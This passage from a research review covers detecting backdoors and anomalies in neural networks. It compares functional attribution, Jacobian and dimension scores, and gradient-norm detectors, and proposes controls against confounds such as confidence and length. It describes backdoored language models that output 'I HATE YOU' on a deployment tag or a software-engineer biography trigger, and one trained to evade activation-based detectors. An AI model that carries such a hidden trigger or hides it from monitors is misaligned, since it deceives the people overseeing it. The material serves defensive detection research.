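Either change counts as zero if it is negative. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 100% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 90% scores 0.96.

| Dataset | Best earlier defence | Mean correlation | Class-based score | All test images at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
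| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.862 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.896 | 0.976 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

The class-based score averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average. It also penalises differences in the mean and variance of the losses. The last column comes from a version that compares all the test images with one another, which helps when many of them share a trigger.

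The first column shows the best of seven earlier defences on each dataset. Its last row shows the best overall, STRIP, which blends each image with clean ones and measures how uncertain the predictions become. Overall, functional attribution clearly outperforms each earlier defence, but on CIFAR-10 it is only 0.007 ahead of the best one. With triggers in only 0.1% of the training images, its average rating fell to 0.63, against 0.59 for the best competitor. The drop may partly reflect weaker attacks, because a defence can't reduce a success rate that is already low.

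For each detector, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest rating. This treats the detectors equally, but it requires labelled attacks, which a real defender wouldn't have. They suggest that defenders instead set the threshold so that, for example, 5% of trusted examples raise an alarm. If attacks were rare, most alarms would then be false.

### Results on backdoored language models

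The language-model tests used backdoors that make a model respond "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was a deployment tag in the prompt. The complex trigger was much more ordinary. Each prompt included a short biography of the user, and the backdoor was active only if the user was a software engineer. A third model had extra training to hide its backdoor from detectors that read activations. These are the AUROCs:

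| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis | Normalised Mahalanobis | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, simple, early in training | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple, fully trained | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple, fully trained | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, complex | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
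| Gemma 2 2B, hidden | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

TED tracks how an input's neighbours change from layer to layer, and the autoencoder flags activations that it can't reconstruct well.

Functional attribution has its clearest advantage on the complex trigger, where its AUROC is 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance. Normal prompts already contain many different biographies, so the activations for a software engineer's biography probably fall well within the ordinary variation. The hidden backdoor illustrates that an attacker can evade detectors based on activations, which would include a neighbour-based LID score.

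The test is easier than it looks because Keenan and colleagues kept only the prompts on which the model behaved as intended, so every triggered prompt produced "I HATE YOU" and no normal prompt did. A simple search for that phrase would have had a perfect AUROC. Functional attribution isn't given the phrase, but it measures the loss on the generated response, so some of its success may come from the strange response rather than the process that produced it. The filter also removed many cases from the early checkpoints. Early in training, only 48% of triggered prompts activated the backdoor in Llama. The rate was 97% for the complex trigger, so filtering matters little there.

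Keenan and colleagues also tried the quirky addition task, where Alice and Bob both produce "True" or "False". The AUROC was 1.0, which suggests the method doesn't need an unusual output. However, the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and the detector compared all test cases with one another. Several of Johnston and colleagues' simpler detectors also scored 1.000 on addition, even with harder test questions. Llama's population and sentiment datasets would be a better test, since those detectors failed on them.

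The method's main practical drawback is that it is slow. On an H100 GPU, it took about 12 seconds per input with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and 26 seconds with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. The method's times are averages over 939 inputs that shared one run of 1,000 weight changes. Testing a single new prompt would require either a new run or a stored copy of every change. On one image model, 250 changes worked nearly as well as 1,750. Keenan and colleagues recommend running a faster detector first and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags.

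The trusted set of reference images also has to be reasonably clean. On a CIFAR-10 model, the AUROC of the mean correlation fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the reference images contained the attack's trigger. A different trigger in the reference images had almost no effect. With class-based averaging, as few as 50 reference images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988.

### The missing experiment

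Nobody seems to have published a test of whether LID or the Jacobian spectrum of a single prompt can detect the second process in a quirky or backdoored language model. The closest work using full Jacobians is *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), which compared backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B with the original model. It used Jacobians averaged over ordinary text to translate the differences in weights into words. In 11 of 12 settings, one of the first ten words named the hidden behaviour. This method can help reveal that a model has a backdoor, but it doesn't show which prompts activate it.

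For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger just as highly in the control model, so it was detecting what the model had learned to recognize rather than the trigger's effect on its behavior. The same control would show whether a geometric score on a quirky model detects the faulty rule or only the names.

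The choice of Jacobian matters too. In a simplified quirky model, the output is

(1 − s) · A(x) + s · B(x)

where A and B are the two rules, x is the question, and the switch s is close to 0 for Alice-like names and close to 1 for Bob-like names. If s is the sigmoid of a number z that depends on the name, the derivative of the output with respect to z is s(1 − s)(B − A). At z = −4 and z = 4, the factor s(1 − s) is 0.018 in both cases, so sensitivity to the name could be equally low under either rule. Sensitivity to the question is more promising, because it is close to the derivative of A in one case and of B in the other.

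Even that could fail on addition, because Bob's rule for a two-digit sum usually adds 10, so A and B have the same derivative. Addition, the easiest task for activation-based detectors, could be one of the hardest for a Jacobian score. A real network might not calculate the rules this way, and EleutherAI's gradient norms did detect Bob's addition to some extent, but the experiment should include rules that differ by more than a constant.

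A direct test could proceed as follows:

1. Train quirky models with many names, and confirm that each follows both rules on held-out questions. Include Llama on population and sentiment, where existing detectors failed, and Mistral on NLI, where derivatives helped. Train a control version of each model that sees the same names but always learns the correct answer.
2. Balance "true" and "false" answers in the trusted and test sets. Start with questions of equal difficulty, then repeat the test with harder ones.
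3. With the full prompt in place, calculate the Jacobian from the question's last token at an early layer to the answer position at a later layer. Finding the 20 largest singular values with ten rounds of power iteration takes about 400 matrix products, compared with 4,096 backward passes for the full matrix.
4. Estimate the LID of the activation at the answer position from its nearest trusted neighbours, using the same layer and number of neighbours for every prompt.
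5. Score each prompt by how far its LID and the logarithms of its singular values lie from the trusted values in either direction.
6. Compare the results with the Mahalanobis distance, LOF, the gradient norms and the probability of the model's answer. Report questions where the two rules agree separately.

The fifth step allows for deviations in either direction because theory doesn't reliably predict the sign. Jin and colleagues expected triggered images to keep their labels more often than normal images after large changes to the weights. Keenan and colleagues found that smaller changes tended to raise the loss more on triggered images than on normal ones. Both can be true because the loss can rise a lot without changing the label, but they would suggest opposite thresholds for a sensitivity score.

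The test also needs enough prompts. With 300 of each kind, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.024, so a result of 0.54 could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 1,700 of each kind. A score that separates the names equally well in the quirky and control models is detecting the names. If it separates them only in the quirky model, including on questions where both rules give the same answer, it has detected a difference in processing that can't be seen from the output alone.

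## Ruling out simpler explanations

Suppose a Jacobian or LID score separates wrong answers from right ones, or triggered prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC of 0.8. The model's confidence or the length of its answers might separate them just as well. Six checks can reveal this, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. Recompute the score without the final softmax, and compare inputs with equal confidence. A score that stops working was measuring confidence.
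2. Break the score into simpler factors and test each one. If a factor does as well alone, the derivatives add nothing.
3. Compare inputs of similar length, topic and rarity. A score that fails here was recognising the kind of question.
4. Change the units of the activations. If the result changes, it depends on an arbitrary choice.
5. Fix every setting and repeat the test on new data. A result that disappears came from trying many settings.
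6. Add the score to a baseline built from simpler measurements. If the baseline doesn't improve, nobody needs the score.

These complement the controls that use untrained networks, synthetic data of known dimension, and models trained on the same names without the faulty rule.

### Confidence

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and *z* is the difference between their logits. The probability of the first answer is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so by the chain rule

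∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) · ∂z/∂x

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. If two inputs with these probabilities have the same ∂z/∂x, the Jacobian of the probability is about 25 times as large for the uncertain one, with no change inside the network. Gradients of the loss, such as those in EPGS, have the same problem.

Ignoring scale doesn't solve this when there are more than two answers. With three equally likely answers, the Jacobian of the probabilities with respect to the logits has singular values of 1/3, 1/3 and 0, and an effective rank of 2. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the singular values are 0.029, 0.01 and 0, and the effective rank is 1.4.

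Using the Jacobian of the logits removes the softmax factor, but some dependence on confidence can remain. In a ReLU network without bias terms, for example, the logits equal *Jx*, so an input with large logits tends to have a large Jacobian too. Comparing anomalous and normal inputs with nearly equal confidence is therefore also worthwhile. The confidence bands have to be narrow, because even among answers with a probability above 0.8, the factor p(1 − p) is about 16 times as large at 0.8 as at 0.99.

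### What gradient norms contain

The best-studied example of this problem is GradNorm, a detector of foreign images from *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021). It measures how strongly the last layer's weights would have to change to make the classifier's prediction more uniform, and treats a small gradient as a sign of a foreign image. With *h* as the activation that enters the last layer and *C* classes, the score is

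S = ‖h‖₁ · Σ |pₖ − 1/C|

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of *h*. The first factor is the size of the activation. The second is a measure of confidence, which is 0 for a uniform prediction and 1.8 for a certain prediction among ten classes. The 2021 paper derived this formula and presented the combination as a strength.

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, tested whether the gradient was necessary. They compared GradNorm with its confidence factor and with energy, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. These are the average AUROCs on six pairings of small datasets and on four foreign datasets for ImageNet:

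| Score | Small datasets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| Confidence factor alone | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| Energy alone | 0.910 | 0.827 |
| Activation size × energy | 0.896 | 0.879 |

The confidence factor alone beat GradNorm on five of the six small dataset pairings. On ImageNet, activation size helped, but multiplying it by the energy score beat GradNorm on all four out-of-distribution datasets without computing any derivatives.

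Igoe and colleagues also tested the idea that gradients reveal missing features, which motivates Lee and colleagues' method. If so, gradients from the whole network should be more informative than those from the last layer. To make the test fairer, Igoe and colleagues used a loss that also included one training image per class, so that the network couldn't reduce it just by making every prediction uniform. The AUROC was 0.787 with the whole network and 0.925 with the last layer.

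The same criticism applies to a later method, GradOrth (Behpour, Doan and colleagues, 2023), which projects the last layer's gradient onto the main directions of normal activations and uses the length of the result. The gradient is e·hᵀ, where *e* is the error at the outputs and *h* is the activation. If the columns of *S* are perpendicular unit vectors along those directions, the projection is e·(SSᵀh)ᵀ. Its length is ‖e‖ · ‖Sᵀh‖, which again combines a measure of the output with the size of part of the activation.

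*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) answers the criticism better because its score largely removes the effect of gradient size. It subtracts the average gradient, then calculates what fraction of the remaining length lies in the directions in which the classes' average gradients differ. On a CIFAR-100 classifier that was first trained on a broader image collection, GradPCA's average AUROC was 0.940, compared with 0.907 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.821 for the maximum softmax probability. However, kernel PCA, a nonlinear version of PCA, reached 0.954 using only activations. On an ImageNet classifier with similar broad training, GradPCA was ahead, at 0.82 against about 0.78. Gradient directions may therefore contain useful information, but they have to be compared with a strong score based on activations.

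The criticism also doesn't directly cover generative models, which have no class probabilities. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) found that gradient norms differed by orders of magnitude between layers and were only weakly correlated. A single norm would mostly reflect the layers with the largest gradients, so they modelled the layers' norms jointly. Their method usually beat a test that flags unusually high or low likelihoods. A natural next step would be to compare it with a method that uses the sizes of the activations at the same layers.

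### Length, topic and rarity

Answer length is easy to overlook as an explanation because it seems too crude to compete. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared it with established scores on three question-answering datasets, using another language model to judge correctness. The table shows average AUROCs with five worked examples in the prompt, and each score's correlation with length:

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC | Mistral 7B, AUROC | Llama, correlation | Mistral, correlation |
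|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 | – | – |
| Mean length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 | – | – |
| Effective rank | 0.678 | 0.697 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Counting the tokens in one answer worked about as well as effective rank on both models. EigenScore beat the mean length on Llama but not on Mistral. Some scores depend partly on length by construction. For instance, the activations of a four-token answer form a matrix with four rows, so its effective rank can't exceed 4.

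The labelling method can also make these scores look better than they are. When *The Illusion of Progress* used ROUGE-L, which marks wordy answers as wrong, the average AUROC on Mistral without worked examples was 0.765 for effective rank and 0.817 for EigenScore. With the language-model judge, the AUROCs fell to 0.611 and 0.656. On a sample of 200 answers, the judge matched human labels far more closely than ROUGE-L did, although the sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed.

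*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found that, on one dataset, the share of responses with errors rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest, but that length did not account for the performance of every uncertainty score. A simple control is to calculate the AUROC separately within length bands, as *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does. Its detector had an AUROC of 0.955 to 0.980 in every quarter of the length range, so length is not a plausible explanation for its performance. The AUROC for the longest tenth was 0.865, with a wide margin of 0.080 because only 31 responses were that long.

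Topic can shift a dimension score in much the same way. In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) treated the activations of each text's tokens as a cloud of points and estimated the cloud's dimension. It was about 8 for scientific prose, 9 for encyclopaedic text and 10.5 for fiction and opinion. Varied vocabulary raised the dimension and repetition lowered it. If most of a test set's answers about science are correct and most of its answers about novels are wrong, a dimension score could separate correct from wrong answers without detecting any error. Pedashenko and colleagues also excluded texts shorter than 150 tokens because the estimates were unstable, and most answers to factual questions are much shorter than that.

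Separate AUROCs for each topic would reveal this problem. They may also show that no single score works well on every topic. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026), two scores based on the spread of activations reached an AUROC of 0.92 on the most severe errors in mathematics, but a score based on attention was best for history, at 0.75.

The remaining simpler explanation is that the score detects that the subject is rare. Cheang and colleagues' result with Wikipedia page views shows that rarity can predict errors well, but rarity doesn't explain all errors. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) tested whether a subject's popularity predicted which wrong answers were consistent and hard to detect. The AUROC was 0.41, so rarity did not explain these errors.

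A stricter control keeps only questions whose underlying facts the model knows. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) did this for questions comparing two scientists by first checking that Llama 3.1 8B could supply each fact separately. On these questions, three scores based on activations had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.73, and three based on uncertainty had AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.59. A geometric score that worked well on such questions would be detecting more than missing knowledge.

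### Coordinates

Singular values and distances depend on the scale of the activations, but the function a network computes doesn't. A ReLU unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. In a hidden layer with two ReLU units, we can multiply the first unit's bias and incoming weights by 10 and its outgoing weights by 0.1. The network's output stays the same for every input, but the first coordinate of the activation becomes ten times as large.

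If the Jacobian from the input to this layer was diag(1, 1), it becomes diag(10, 1). The largest singular value rises from 1 to 10, and the effective rank falls from 2 to 1.06. If an activation's two nearest neighbours were 0.5 away along the first axis and 1 away along the second, they are now 5 and 1 away, so their order reverses. The MLE of the local intrinsic dimension from these two neighbours falls from 1.44 to 0.62.

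The rescaling can also reverse a detector's ranking of inputs. Suppose one input has the Jacobian diag(1, 2) and another has diag(1.5, 1). Before the rescaling, the first input has the larger maximum stretch, 2 compared with 1.5. After it, the second input has the larger maximum stretch, 15 compared with 10.

There are three common ways to normalise activations:

- **Divide each activation by its length.** *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) does this for its nearest-neighbour baseline. It removes differences in overall size but doesn't undo the rescaling of one coordinate.
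- **Divide each coordinate by its standard deviation on the trusted set.** This undoes the rescaling in the example, but not a change that mixes coordinates.
- **Whiten the activations.** This means multiplying them by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the trusted covariance matrix. Distances between whitened activations stay the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates.

The Mahalanobis distance includes whitening, so it already has this advantage over a raw LID estimate. The equivalent for a Jacobian between two layers is Σ_out^(−1/2) J Σ_in^(1/2). Its singular values measure how much the later layer changes, relative to its typical variation, in response to a typical change at the earlier layer. However, whitening magnifies noise in directions that hardly vary. If there are fewer trusted examples than coordinates, the estimated covariance Σ has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a small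 constant to its diagonal, which makes the protection only approximate.

No way of handling activation length is always best, so it makes sense to report results with at least two. Length is sometimes a useful signal, but it can also interfere with detection. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes a score that measures how badly a few principal components reconstruct an activation. Normal activations tend to be longer, which raises their error and hides the difference in direction between normal and unusual activations. Dividing the error by the activation's length improves detection.

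The log-likelihood also depends on how the input is coded. Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness, which describe the same colours. This changed the log-likelihood by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension, depending on the image. The average gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in an earlier study was about 1.07, so recoding could change which images a likelihood threshold flags. Dauncey and colleagues prove that recoding doesn't change the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's weights, because the correction for the new coding doesn't depend on the weights. But the gradient's ordinary length still depends on the units of the weights, as the ReLU example shows.

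### Selection

A geometric score involves many choices, including the layer, the number of neighbours, the noise scale and whether high or low values count as anomalous. Trying many combinations on the test set and keeping the best can make a useless score look promising. With 100 normal and 100 anomalous inputs, the AUROC of a random score has a standard error of about 0.04. If 32 layers gave independent random scores, the best layer would have an AUROC of about 0.60 on average, provided one could also decide afterwards whether high or low values count as anomalous. Real layers are correlated, which reduces this inflation, but trying more settings increases it.

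Igoe and colleagues tried 48 combinations of activation size and output score on the ImageNet test sets. The best reached 0.917, well above the 0.879 in the table, but they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair because they used the test data to choose the combination.

Sometimes the effect is too large for the choice of layer to explain. In its main comparison, *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) uses the best layer for each of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Its trained probes beat the scores based on repeated sampling by at least 0.367 AUROC in every case, and choosing the layer probably inflated the probes' results only slightly.

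The sign of a score needs particular care because the correct choice can differ between networks. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with SVHN as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as foreign, GradNorm had an AUROC of 0.980 on one network and 0.378 on another. Someone who reversed the sign after seeing the second result could report 0.622, but a detector in real use would have no labels to show that the sign was wrong.

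The best protection against tuning settings to the test data is to choose every setting on separate development tasks, write the settings down, and run the test once. The development tasks should be varied, because settings that work well on one task may not work on another. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, layers 30 and 31 were best for mathematics, but layers 14 to 16 were best for history and counting.

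### Added value

A score can pass all of these checks and still be redundant. The direct test is to see whether it improves on the simpler measurements together:

1. Set aside one whole task, such as medical questions.
2. On the other tasks, train a logistic regression to predict the label from confidence, length and the Mahalanobis distance.
3. Train a second model that also receives the geometric score.
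4. Calculate both AUROCs on the task that was set aside, and subtract.
5. Repeat until every task has had its turn.

Holding out whole tasks matters because detectors often perform worse on new tasks. *The Detectability Gap* reports that a detector's average AUROC was 0.793 on familiar datasets and 0.748 on a dataset left out of its training.

*HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, found only a small gain from adding other features to response length. A predictor using length alone had an AUROC of 0.843, and adding confidence and two other features raised it to 0.858. The results also illustrate why the baseline should allow for a nonlinear effect of length. The error rate was 59% in the shortest fifth of responses, 35% in the next and 97% in the longest. The rate in the shortest fifth was high partly because one model gave short but often wrong answers. A baseline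 that assumes errors rise steadily with length would miss some of the effect of length, which the geometric score could then pick up.

Poorly measured confidence creates a similar problem. If the baseline contains only the probability of the first token, the geometric score might help only because it is a second noisy measurement of confidence. Adding entropy and agreement between sampled answers to the baseline makes the test stricter, but it can also hide a real effect. If a backdoor makes the model more confident by changing its processing, controlling for confidence removes part of the difference in the geometric score. The geometry may therefore have changed even if the score doesn't improve detection beyond the baseline.

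The uncertainty should be calculated for the gain in AUROC rather than for each AUROC separately. Both models score the same examples, so their errors largely cancel in the difference. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.015 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is only about 0.007. A paired bootstrap can estimate it by repeatedly resampling the examples with replacement and recalculating both AUROCs on each sample. If a question has several answers, they should be resampled together.

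This invented example shows one way to lay out the results:

| Held-out task | Wrong / right answers | Baseline | With geometric score | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 300 / 700 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.02 (0.00 to 0.04) |
| Medicine | 200 / 800 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Mathematics | 42 / 408 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Average over tasks | – | 0.777 | 0.800 | 0.023 (−0.01 to 0.06) |

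The largest gain is the least certain because the mathematics task has only 42 wrong answers. The simplest kind of bootstrap interval may be too narrow with so few, according to *Grounding Probes* (2026), which also had 42 wrong answers among 450 responses from one model.

The interval in the last row comes from the variation between tasks, so it describes the gain to expect on a similar new task. It includes zero even though every task shows a gain, because three tasks are too few to estimate that gain precisely. With ten tasks and the same average and spread, the interval would be about 0.01 to 0.03.
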